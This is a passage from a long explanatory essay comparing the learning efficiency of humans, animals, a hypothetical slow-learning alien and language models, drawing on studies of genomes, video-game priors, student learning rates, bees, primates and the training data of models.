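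Calendar years have a different weakness, because they depend on how fast the agent gets experience. OpenAI Five, for example, fitted its 45,000 years of play into less than a year by running many copies of the game at once. The amount of experience is the best of the three units for measuring how well an agent learns, but it leaves open whether to count hours, words, attempts or bits, and whether to start at birth.

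### Evolution as training

Some animals are born knowing things that others would have to learn. Deer mice of different species dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind of burrow its biological parents dig. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces to other things when they first see them. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) uses these examples to argue that much of what looks like fast learning in animals comes from evolution.

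Zador, a neuroscientist, describes learning within an animal's lifetime as nested inside the slower process of evolution. Natural selection keeps the brains that suit their surroundings, so evolution also extracts regularities from the world, using the experience of quadrillions of animals. An artificial neural network, a program made of simple connected units, usually starts with random connections and has to do both jobs in one training run. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for that training as "supervised learning". An alien born with less built in than a human would also have to do some of evolution's job, along with its own learning, in its 2,000 years.

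But if evolution counts as training, the alien's long childhood hardly matters. Vertebrates emerged about 500 million years ago, and adding 20 or 2,000 years to that gives totals that differ by less than one part in 200,000. The species with the longer line of ancestors would then have trained longer, and that could easily be humans rather than the alien's species.

Leaving evolution out also gives odd results. A spider is ready to hunt when it is born, so if its training starts at birth, it learned to hunt from no experience and must be a brilliant learner, which nobody believes. Chollet's formula avoids this result by counting an agent's priors as well as its experience. It therefore includes how much evolution passed on, but not how many years evolution took.

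### What fits in a genome

Patel thinks evolution passed down too little information through the genome to explain how fast humans learn. He puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the largest AI models take up terabytes. The genome therefore has no room for anything like the contents of a trained model. He thinks evolution more probably found good settings for learning, such as how readily connections in the brain change, and good goals for it, while each person still has to do the actual learning.

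Zador's figure for the genome is generous. The genome has about three billion letters, and each takes two bits to record because there are four kinds. That makes about 0.75 gigabytes, which Zador rounds up to 1. This count includes DNA that doesn't code for proteins, though some of that DNA controls when genes are active, so it may still matter to the brain. Zador then estimates what a full wiring diagram would need. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and recording where each connection goes takes 37 bits. The total is about half a million times what the genome can hold.

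Zador and Patel agree that a baby's brain can't contain a stored copy of an adult's knowledge. But a small genome can determine what is easy to learn. Zador points out that a short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can wire a very large network, though not a very interesting one. More useful rules might make babies look at faces, or treat speech differently from other noise. These rules contain no faces or words, but a baby without them might need many more examples to learn to recognize its mother or to talk.

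Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability can pass through a small genome. They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognize handwritten digits. A second network, about 300 times smaller, stood in for the genome and learned a rule for setting the strength of each connection. A new network wired by this rule got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. With a genome 1,000 times smaller than the network, the score was still 79%. The experiment shows that comparing file sizes can mislead, but its ratios are far below half a million, so it doesn't show that the human genome holds as much ability.

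A better start did not always make the networks better learners. On photographs of things like cars and cats, a network with inherited wiring scored 76% before training, but from there it improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. The wiring for photographs cut training on pictures of house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, but the wiring for digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes. Inheritance can thus shorten an agent's training without improving how it learns, and a species whose inheritance suits one world might learn slowly in another.

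Chollet would discount inherited knowledge but give people credit for an inherited way of learning, which Patel thinks they have. A readiness to learn faces or speech is between the two, because it speeds up learning but only of certain things.

### People without their usual clues

Adults bring a lot of prior knowledge to a new task, wherever they got it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much it helps. They made a simple game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and opens a door. They didn't tell players the goal. They then changed how the game looked, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same, and gave each version to 120 new players.

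| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks replaced the pictures of objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looked like ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes |
| Pictures misled, with fire for ladders and ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| No two ladders or platforms looked alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 minutes |
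| All these kinds of visual clue hidden at once | 20 minutes |

In the hardest of these versions, players died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original, and moved around almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay to get enough people to finish. Several players said they could finish only by memorizing the route.

Tests on a learning program showed that the new pictures weren't simply harder to see. The program played a smaller game because the full one was too big for it. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could be climbed made no significant difference to the program, which had no expectations about keys or ladders. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because it was designed on the assumption that they would.

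The program still learned much more slowly than people did. It needed about 4 million inputs to finish a small game that people finished in a minute, with about 3,000 inputs. At that pace, the 20 minutes people spent on the hardest version of the bigger game would be about 60,000 inputs. Losing their clues slowed people a lot, but not to the program's level. They still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a figure left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even they had great trouble finishing the game, after playing an earlier version hundreds of times.

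Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. The players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

If people's knowledge explains much of their speed, giving a program similar knowledge should make it faster. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that starts by assuming that the world contains objects, that objects of one kind behave alike, and that some of them have goals, such as chasing the player. It tries objects it hasn't touched, works out the game's rules from what happens, and plans its moves by simulating the results. The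 researchers compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. They counted actions rather than seconds because the games kept running while people hesitated but paused for the program.

On 79 of the 90 games, the program's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. A standard learning program without these assumptions was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22 of those. In one game, people and the new program finished every level within 500 actions, while the standard program took 100,000 to win four levels and never won the fifth.

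The alien's factor of 100 is therefore no bigger than the gap between these two programs on most of the games. But the comparison overstates the benefit of prior knowledge, because the new program worked out rules in the same language the games' designers had used to write them, so its assumptions fitted the games unusually well. It was also better at exploring and planning, and when the researchers removed parts of either ability, it failed at many more games. Tsividis and colleagues attribute the human assumptions to "evolution, development and culture", and leave open how much comes from each.

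The experiments on the key and the door leave the question open too. No baby is born knowing that keys open doors, but the expectations that mattered most to the players, such as that separate objects are worth investigating, appear early, since babies have some idea of an object by two months. That leaves little time for learning, but it doesn't prove that the idea is inborn. One way around this difficulty is to start measuring later. Prinster (2019), in *On sample efficiency in artificial and biological agents*, let both kinds of agent go through an initial stage of learning before comparing them on new tasks. This compares how they learn now more fairly, but it leaves out the alien's childhood, which is the part in dispute.

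### Inherited culture

A child of seven can learn to write any whole number using ten digits, including zero. People took thousands of years to come up with this system, but the child's training includes only the lessons, not the work of inventing what they teach. The lessons count because culture, unlike evolution, reaches the child as experience.

How impressive the alien's 2,000 years are depends heavily on how much help it had. If it had teachers and books as good as ours, it learned slowly. But if it grew up alone and worked out arithmetic, medicine and contract law for itself, it did in 2,000 years what took humanity far longer, and it would be a greater genius than any known human. Tsividis and colleagues note that even in a video game, people learn more efficiently by watching an experienced player or reading the instructions than by playing on their own.

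Culture also suits the people who learn it. Children find human languages easy partly because languages that children couldn't learn would have died out. An alien child in a human school would have to learn a language adapted to human brains, and a human child in an alien school might do just as badly.

The same point weakens an argument that humans have a general ability to learn well. *Ilya Sutskever*, an online summary of an interview with the AI researcher, notes that people quickly master mathematics and coding, which didn't exist while humans were evolving. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for algebra in particular, so this is some evidence that people learn well in general. But people invented algebra and programming languages, and they presumably chose forms that people could follow. A fairer test would use a subject that no human had designed.

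### Children and language models

Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, are the nearest thing to a real slow-trained alien. They can match people at many text tasks, but only after training on far more text than any person could read. Patel estimates that someone hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words over 18 years of 16-hour days. He says developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

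Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times, so Patel's summary, "close to a million fold", is at the top of his range. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, but this hardly matters with ratios so large. His figure for people is fairly close to one that language researchers use. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on no more text than a child gets, uses 100 million words as a round number for a child of about 13. At that rate, an 18-year-old would have reached about 140 million. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times the 13-year-old's total.

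Developers train a model in months, so it reaches this standard in less calendar time than a person does, but it needs far more words. Whether it counts as a fast or slow learner therefore depends on the unit used to measure training.

The ratio measures how much text developers gave a model, not how much it needs to match a human. Text has been plentiful, so developers have usually found it cheaper to add more than to get more out of each page. Models also learn more than any one person knows, including dozens of languages and much of medicine, law and programming. If the alien had learned all that in its extra 1,980 years, its abilities would exceed a human's, and the comparison would no longer be between equals.

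Size may also explain part of the gap, because larger models need less text to reach the same level. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion connections and that a leading model has roughly 5 trillion adjustable numbers, which play a similar role. But he calculates from published measurements that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data. If the measured trend holds far beyond the models researchers tested, a gap of at least 5,000-fold remains.

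Evolution might account for some of the remainder, though Patel objects that it can't explain why models also need so much data for each further skill. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Willison, says developers are making "ghosts" and not animals, because models learn by imitating what people have put on the internet. Evolution had already equipped those people to see, talk and count, so anyone who adds evolution to the child's training should arguably add it to the model's too.

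### Sight and hearing

A child also takes in far more than words. When someone says "dog", she can see the dog and touch it. Patel estimates that counting all the senses would raise a person's total by adulthood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 100 billion, a model's training is 100 to 2,000 times as large, and the low end of that range equals the alien's ratio.

Measured in bytes, a child can take in more data than a language model. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in more than 1,000 terabytes through the eyes, over 50 times as much as the text in a training set of 10 trillion tokens. He assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second. Measurements of guinea-pig eyes by Kristin Koch and colleagues suggest a rate nearer 10 bits a second, about an eighth of that. At the lower rate, the child would still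 have taken in about seven times as much data as the text contains, but the total for a model that also trains on images and video would have to include those too.

Patel doubts that this sensory data makes people intelligent. He says blind and deaf people may lack abilities that depend on the missing sense, but their general intelligence is the same as anyone else's. Sight supplies most of the bytes in these estimates, so someone blind from birth takes in only a small part of the total and still learns to reason, plan and talk. This is good evidence that the quantity of data doesn't explain human abilities. Helen Keller, who lost both sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch and earned a university degree.

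He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, and that this is enough. He cites no study, and the claim is doubtful for children whose parents sign, since they may see signs all day as other children hear speech. Deaf children whose families don't sign may get much less language, but they often have lasting difficulties with it, so they don't show that a small amount is enough.

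Sensory experience may still matter despite the evidence from blindness. A blind child can learn by touch that a table has edges and by hearing that a dog has come in. She gets many of the same facts from far less data, because most of what the eyes send is repetition. At 10 million bits a second, a sighted child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 600 million bits but almost no new information. Chollet's formula would leave out the repetition, but nobody knows how to measure what remains for a whole childhood.

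An alien that received 100 times as much experience as a human, measured in bits, is not necessarily a slower learner. If its eyes could pick out ten times as many points across and ten times as many down, it would take in 100 times as many bits as a human child watching the same street.

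## Learning speed and ability in people and animals

The four aliens are hypothetical, but real people and animals learn at different speeds, and researchers have measured whether slower learners are also less able. If they always were, it would be hard to believe that an alien could match a human in ability while learning at a hundredth of the rate.

### Practice and intelligence scores

The psychologist Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence in 1921 as the capacity to acquire capacity, but he later gathered evidence against this definition. He had students practise simple tasks, such as adding and solving anagrams, and compared their improvement with their scores on intelligence tests. By 1946 he had concluded that the two were barely related. Students who improved a lot at one task didn't tend to improve a lot at the others, so there seemed to be no general ability to learn that could be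 the same thing as intelligence.

Critics objected to Woodrow's measure, the gain from first score to last, because luck affects both scores. If a tenth of the variation in each score is luck, and first and last scores correlate at 0.8, then half of the variation in gains is luck. This is because most of the real differences between people appear in both scores and cancel out in the subtraction, but the luck doesn't. Even so, that would only shrink a true correlation of 0.5 between learning and intelligence to about 0.35, so this much luck can't explain why Woodrow found almost no correlation.

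A more serious problem is that the students didn't start with equal skill. Someone who already adds quickly has less room to improve, and may add quickly because they learned well in the past. The best learners could therefore show the smallest gains.

One way round this is to teach people something they can't already know. In 2006 Ben Williams and Stephen Pearlberg showed people ten words on a computer. Each word led to three others, depending on which of three keys the person pressed, and the task was to remember these arbitrary pairings. Scores correlated at about 0.5 with scores on Raven's matrices, which means that the better learner of two people picked at random has the higher Raven's score about two times in three.

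In 2009, Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues gave 169 adolescents the same task and a second one that involved memorizing pairs of words. They also tested mental speed and working memory, the ability to keep things in mind while using them. How well the adolescents learned predicted their intelligence even after the researchers allowed for both. Slow learners may also remember less of what they learn. When Christopher Zerr and colleagues taught adults the meanings of Lithuanian words, the people who needed fewer tries to learn the list remembered more of it later.

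Woodrow's measure thus seems to have hidden a real connection between learning speed and ability. But memorizing arbitrary pairs is not much like learning to read a contract, and if the slower learner is the better reasoner in one out of three pairs of people, many slow learners must reason well.

### Where students start and how fast they improve

Teaching software can record every answer a student gives, so researchers can study learning in real courses. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) used 1.3 million such records from 6,946 students in mathematics, science and language courses, from late elementary school to college. The researchers divided each course into small skills, such as knowing to multiply before subtracting, and counted every problem that needed a skill as one opportunity to practise it.

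They didn't measure progress in percentages, because going from 94% right to 99% is much harder than going from 55% to 60%. They used log odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. On that scale, their model draws a straight line for each student:

log odds of a right answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier opportunities

The model also adjusts both terms for the skill, since some skills are harder or take longer to learn. After the lecture or reading, the typical student began practice getting 65% right and needed about seven opportunities to reach 80%. The table compares students at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

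| | Lower student | Higher student |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by starting level: accuracy at the start | 55% | 75% |
| Ranked by starting level: opportunities needed to reach 80% | 13 | 4 |
| Ranked by learning rate: first gain in accuracy | 1.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Ranked by learning rate: opportunities needed to reach 80% | 8 | 7 |

A slow learner needed about one more practice opportunity than a fast one, while a student who started behind needed about nine more than one who started ahead. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that the students who started ahead had practiced more before the course, for example by talking about fractions with a parent while making pancakes. They mention an earlier study in which children were slower than adults at mentally rotating shapes. The two groups' learning curves matched assuming the adults had already had about 2,000 more practice trials.

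If this is right, differences in ability among students mostly reflect how much they have practiced, and are weak evidence of how efficiently they learn. Koedinger and colleagues even say that, with good conditions and enough effort, "anyone can learn anything they want". They also tried predicting each answer from the calendar time since the student first met the skill, but this worked best in only one of the 20 datasets where they could test it. That result supports measuring training by experience rather than by years.

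Others have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, studied more than 15,000 students working on six geometry topics. All three work for Carnegie Learning, which makes the software the students used. The gap in learning rate between slower and faster students was 4% to 26% of the average rate, depending on the topic. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a similar result from 612,000 student interactions with chemistry software at two-year colleges. Students started the topics that needed mathematics with very different levels of knowledge, but they improved at nearly the same rate.

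### Objections to the finding

The mathematics teacher Justin Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the measure leaves out everything students learn before they start practising. Suppose two students hear the same explanation. One starts practice at 75% correct and reaches 80% after three or four problems, while the other starts at 55% and needs 13. Both improve by just under 0.1 log odds per problem, so the model gives them about the same learning rate, even though the first student seems to have learned faster. Some of what Koedinger and colleagues attribute to earlier practice may instead come from understanding the explanation quickly. Woodrow's gain scores had the same weakness.

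Skycak gives an example from his own teaching. A gifted boy he tutored did about 400 calculus problems and got the top mark of 5 in an advanced exam. Five students in an accelerated class did about 4,000 problems each and averaged 3.6, so they were less able on average despite ten times the practice. But the example covers only six students, and the boy had spent years of weekends talking about mathematics with his tutor before he started calculus.

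The size of the gap also depends on which records the researchers include. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, fitted the same model to 26 of the 27 datasets. Some students had practised a skill only a few times and others hundreds of times. People usually improve fastest at first, so a straight line through 200 attempts is flatter than one through the first 10. Some programs also move students on once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners leave shorter records.

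When Lee and colleagues used only the first ten attempts at each skill, the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118% across the 20 datasets that allowed the comparison, while the spread in starting levels hardly changed. With all the data, a student who is faster than about 84% of the group learns roughly 1.8 times as fast as one who is slower than 84%. With only the first ten attempts, the ratio is about 2.5. Both ratios are approximate because they combine medians from different sets of courses. Lee and colleagues don't claim that ten attempts is the right number, but their result makes it hard to call the regularity a fact about the students.

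So people probably differ in learning rate by more than the original study suggested. But even 2.5 is far below 100. Nobody in these courses learned nearly as slowly as the slow-always alien, so a rule that holds among students might not hold for it.

### Giving slow students more time

The students most like the alien are those who need much more teaching than their classmates to reach the same standard. Mastery learning, which the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom developed in the 1960s, is designed to help such students reach it. The class takes a short test at the end of each unit, and students who fall below the standard get extra teaching and try again. Ordinary courses give everyone the same amount of time, but Bloom wanted to give slower students more so that they would achieve the same results as the rest. He took this idea from Carroll's definition of aptitude as the time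 a student needs to learn.

Bloom estimated that the slowest students in an ordinary class needed about five times as long as the fastest to learn the same material, and he thought mastery learning could reduce this to about three to one. His reason was that slow students often struggle with a unit because they never properly learned the one before. By 1976 he claimed that, in good conditions, most students become very similar in how fast they learn. Koedinger and colleagues, whose own results agree with him, say he provided no evidence for this. In 1984 Marshall Arlin reviewed studies of mastery classes and argued that the slower students still needed considerably more time.

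Mastery learning also suggests that slow learners are usually less able in ordinary life because everyone gets roughly the same number of years to learn. Suppose two children each spend 12,000 hours in school, and one needs 10 hours to learn a topic while the other needs 30. The first leaves school having learned 1,200 topics and the second 400. If the second child could stay for 36,000 hours, they would also learn 1,200.

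The alien had enough time to learn, since its childhood lasted 100 times as long as a human's. If slow learning and low ability are correlated in people only because slow learners run out of time, the correlation gives no reason to expect low ability in the alien. It could still give a reason if slow learning and poor reasoning have a common cause in the brain. Williams and Pearlberg's result is slight evidence for this, because a Raven's puzzle depends much less on accumulated knowledge than a school exam does.

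A student who passes every test in a mastery class has matched the other students only on those tests. If the student needed three times as long to pass, a teacher can fairly suspect that they may still do worse on a problem the teacher didn't think of. The same suspicion about the alien would be mistaken, because the alien matches a human on unfamiliar problems too.

### Bees, babies and mice

Learning speed seems to be a poor guide to how intelligent a species is. In the 1980s the psychologist Wilhelm Angermeier compared how quickly different animals learned to do something simple for a reward. Honeybees learned fastest and human infants slowest. Bees learn colours particularly quickly, and need only a few visits to learn which colour of artificial flower contains sugar water.

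Anyone who rejects learning speed as a measure of intelligence because it ranks a bee above a baby is assuming that humans have to come top. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum makes a similar point in an extract from *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021), published by Literary Hub. He says that if we start by assuming that intelligence is whatever humans have, humans will inevitably have more of it than other animals.

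There are two better reasons to distrust the ranking. Bees live on nectar and pollen, so they have evolved to remember what flowers look like, whereas a baby has no special reason to care which colour comes with a reward. In Chollet's terms, the bee has more priors for this task. Infants are also not representative of humans in general. In *Associative learning via eyeblink conditioning differs by age from infancy to adulthood*, people learned to blink at a signal that came before a puff of air to the eye. School-age children and adults did nearly all their learning on the first day, but infants' responses rose by another 47% to 87% on the second.

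A single animal can also learn one task quickly and another slowly. *Learning, fast and slow* (2022) notes that animals learn to avoid a food after it makes them very sick once. Laboratory mice need a handful of encounters with a moving insect to stop fearing it, and about ten rewards to learn a maze route that takes nine bits to describe, equivalent to nine left-or-right choices. Students in Koedinger and colleagues' courses needed about seven opportunities to improve from 65% to 80% on one small skill. Counting trials would suggest that a mouse in a maze learns about as fast as a child studying fractions, but we learn very little about either from this comparison.

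The same task may be harder for some animals than for others. When researchers trained humans, monkeys, tree shrews and rats to pick out one of three images by its contrast, the rats learned more slowly than the others, reached a lower peak and were worse at applying what they had learned to new contrasts. But rats also have poor eyesight, which may explain both their slow learning and their low ability. The psychologist Euan Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, defended comparisons between distantly related species against critics who thought that each species' way of learning was too specialized to compare. But he suggested assuming that vertebrates other than humans are all equally intelligent until someone rules out differences in their senses, their movements and how much they want the reward as explanations for how they perform.

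Two species can also learn different things from the same lesson, a difference that a measure of learning speed would not capture. *Structuring the World* describes an experiment by Aurore Avarguès-Weber and colleagues, who showed honeybees, human adults and infants the same scenes of several shapes. The bees applied what they had learned to new scenes as successfully as the humans did. They first learned how often single shapes appeared and then which shapes appeared together, but they showed no sign of learning that one shape predicts another. Humans learned the larger groupings first.

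Chittka, Rossiter and colleagues (2012), in *What is comparable in comparative cognition?*, argue that judging how advanced a species' thinking is requires knowing how its brain does it, since completely different circuits may produce the same ability. The number of trials an animal needs to learn a task is therefore a poor measure on its own.

Comparing members of one species avoids many of these problems. *Fast learning bumblebees reap greater nectar rewards* (2008), a university press release, describes an experiment by the biologists Nigel Raine and Lars Chittka on twelve bumblebee colonies. Bumblebees naturally prefer blue, but these colonies had to learn that yellow flowers held the nectar. The colonies that learned fastest collected the most nectar outdoors, and the slowest collected about 40% less than the fastest. Flowers fill and empty through the day, so foragers have to keep learning.

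In *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees*, Raine and Chittka (2012) tested whether bees that learn quickly find it harder to change a habit. They taught bees to visit yellow flowers, then moved the reward to blue ones. The quick learners were no worse at switching. But an animal that learns one kind of thing quickly doesn't always learn another quickly. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether bumblebees that learn colours quickly also learn scents quickly, and honeybees that quickly learn which scent brings a reward are not especially quick to learn which one brings something unpleasant.

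In bumblebees, then, faster learning does go with better performance, at least in a job that requires constant learning.

### The slow-trained ape

Humans train for longer than other apes. A young chimpanzee finds most of its own food soon after its mother weans it, at about five. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2000 that people in hunter-gatherer societies don't produce as much food as they eat until their late teens. Hunting takes even longer to master. In 2020 Jeremy Koster and colleagues analysed about 23,000 records of hunting by more than 1,800 people in 40 places, and found that hunters were most productive, on average, between the ages of 30 and 35. Hunters in the same place differed less in how fast they improved than in how fast they later declined, which is a little like the regularity among students.

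An intelligent animal can take a long time to train. Humans take three or four times as long as chimpanzees to become able to feed themselves, and they are carried, fed and corrected for much of that time. Ranking animals' intelligence by how soon they can look after themselves would wrongly place humans below chimpanzees, because it would treat long training as a sign of low intelligence.

Among primates, a long childhood is if anything a sign of high intelligence. In 2016, Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd compared groups of primates, using the age of weaning to measure how helpless the infants were. The species with the most helpless infants tended to have the most intelligent adults. Piantadosi and Kidd suggest that helplessness in infants and intelligence in adults each lead to more of the other. A baby with a large brain has to be born early, while its head can still fit through the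 birth canal, so it is helpless for longer. Looking after a helpless baby takes intelligent parents, which favours larger brains, so babies have to be born even earlier.

On this account, infancy is long partly because the brain has so much growing left to do, and adults are intelligent partly because they have to keep such infants alive. Neither explanation involves needing more lessons. The account therefore supports the case for an alien whose training took longer because it grew slowly. A primatologist who knew only that its childhood lasted 2,000 years might well guess that the adults were unusually intelligent, although a trend among monkeys and apes can't be trusted that far beyond its range.

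The chimpanzee's ranking is also unfair because it compares the time two species take to reach different levels. A human child takes longer to grow up than a young chimpanzee but ends up able to do far more. A fairer comparison is how long each takes to reach the same ability. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children, who were younger than most of the chimpanzees, did about as well as them on problems about space, quantity and cause, and much better on tasks that involved learning from others or understanding what they wanted. Humans therefore seem to reach a chimpanzee's level in some kinds of thinking quite early, even though they take much longer to become independent.

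Chimpanzees never learn most adult human abilities, so there is no chimpanzee training time to compare with the human one. People have raised chimpanzees at home and taught them signs for years, but none has learned to follow a legal argument. Humans spend much of their extra training on abilities like this one.

The alien's 2,000 years of training gave it only the abilities that a human gains in 20. The comparison with apes is therefore a good argument against the view that longer training always means a less intelligent adult, but not against the narrower view that it does so when the resulting abilities are the same.

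A closer comparison would need two species that reach roughly the same skill after very different amounts of training time. Kershenbaum, in Literary Hub, describes one possible pair, chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows, whose last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago. Chimpanzees strip sticks to fish termites out of their nests, and the crows shape twigs to pull insects out of logs. A young crow makes tools about as well as an adult by the age of one or so, whereas a chimpanzee usually takes several years to become good at fishing for termites. Kershenbaum counts both among the most intelligent animals on the planet and does not base that judgment on how long each takes to learn.

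Crows do start with an advantage, because hand-raised ones begin poking twigs into holes without ever having seen another crow do it. The comparison is also inexact, since chimpanzees and crows differ in most of their other abilities. A biologist who thought the chimpanzee less intelligent for its slow start could cite one of those differences as support, and a critic could cite one in reply. Neither could do this with the alien and the human, because their abilities are the same.

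## What a long training says about later learning

A car insurer charges more to a driver who has had three accidents. The accidents are evidence of how well the person drives today, though they are not part of it. Even someone who holds the capability view can treat the alien's 2,000 years of training the same way, as evidence of how it will cope with something new.

Suppose an employer knows only that an adult alien needed 100 times as much experience as a human to reach adult abilities. Software that a person learns in 40 hours could also take the alien 40 hours, if it was slow only during that early learning, or 4,000 hours, if it is still 100 times slower than a person.

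### Two programmers

In *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel's November 2025 interview, Sutskever describes two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes all the proof techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel guesses the student who practised for 100 hours will have the better career, and Sutskever agrees. He says such people have "it", and that he knew one as an undergraduate.

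The students' practice times happen to differ by the same ratio as the alien's and a human's training times. The argument is good because if two people reach a similar level and one of them practised far less, something else must have made up the difference. That will probably help with the next task too, while memorized contest techniques may not.

But Sutskever doesn't say that the hard-working student needed 10,000 hours of practice. Perhaps that student was just as good after 100 hours and kept practising in order to win. The alien did need its extra experience, so in that respect its record is a worse sign for later learning than the student's. Its record is a better sign in another respect, because the alien already has all the abilities of an adult human and only its learning is in doubt. The students are alike only in contests, and their careers may depend on other abilities in which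 they already differ.

Sutskever uses the students to explain why language models do well on hard tests and then make strange mistakes in ordinary work. In his example, someone asks a model to fix a bug in a program, and the model introduces a second. When the person points this out, it fixes the second bug and brings back the first. Developers train models on every contest problem they can find and then make more by varying them, so he thinks a model is like the student with 10,000 hours, only more so. He says models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

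He also suspects that developers choose training tasks that resemble well-known tests because they want good scores when they release a model. That would explain much of the gap between models' test scores and their performance in ordinary work, but it does not apply to the alien, which does as well as a human at both.

### Teaching a trained model something new

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that after the long training, each new skill developers want a model to have still takes at least hundreds of human experts. They write sample answers, draw up marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, but one common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands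 of times. Patel says an educated person doesn't need "100 different professors" to learn a new programming language.

If Patel is right, today's models resemble the slow-always alien, because their enormous first training has not helped them learn later skills quickly. He sees the same thing in robotics. A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but their robots still can't do complex, open-ended work.

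Job advertisements show how much training companies buy, though, which may be more than the minimum a model needs. A company that sells one model to millions of customers wants it to handle every odd kind of document, and may hire another hundred experts for a small gain in reliability. A person learning to tidy up Word files isn't expected to meet that standard. The robot comparison is also uneven, because the person operating the robot has been reaching for things since infancy.

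### Learning from one example

The LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that quick learning depends largely on the representations a learner already has. A child who knows about horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" when someone points at one, because most of the learning happened earlier. Similarly, a leading language model will often pick up a new notation from a single example. It can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once, and it adopts a project's coding conventions within a session. If the alien spent its childhood acquiring representations that humans acquire with less training, it may now learn as quickly as a human.

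The post describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied students' learning rates. They first trained a model on sequences of grids that changed according to a hidden rule. Each sequence had its own rule, so the model had to work out the rule to predict what came next. The model then learned from ordinary text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. Starting with ordinary text instead helped less, even with ten times as much of it. Early experience can therefore make later learning faster, as it must have done for the slow-once alien, although the speedup in this experiment was far smaller than a factor of 100.

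The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objects in the comments. He agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving with everything a self-driving program has trained on. In the fairer comparison he proposes, the program first spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then gets 30 hours of driving with very little instruction. He says that no existing general-purpose learning program would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have built it by now, because this would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

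The post's author partly concedes the point, agreeing that programs still lack some of the ideas they would need to keep learning as people do, but also blames the car's small computer. The author sees about a 60% chance that a far larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. Two years of non-stop driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times what the teenager gets, though the program would have had no childhood to prepare it.

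Byrnes has another objection, about what to count as practice. Some programs need little contact with the world because they rehearse in a simulation of their own. His example is a game-playing program that trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 games and simulated the rest, he would still consider the 40 million games important. The same doubt could arise about an alien that learns the cello in as many lessons as a human needs but rehearses each one in its head for a month. Chollet's measure does not count the rehearsal, because it brings in no new information, but the delay would matter to an employer who had to wait for the alien to finish.

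Patel and the post's author may both be right, because they are describing different kinds of learning. A model normally retains what it learns from a manual only while the manual, or notes on it, remain in the text it is working from. To give it a large and lasting skill, developers usually train it again, which is when they hire the experts. The slow-always alien likewise falls behind only on larger skills, so an employer could not tell which alien they had hired from one quick success with a small task.

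### Games without instructions

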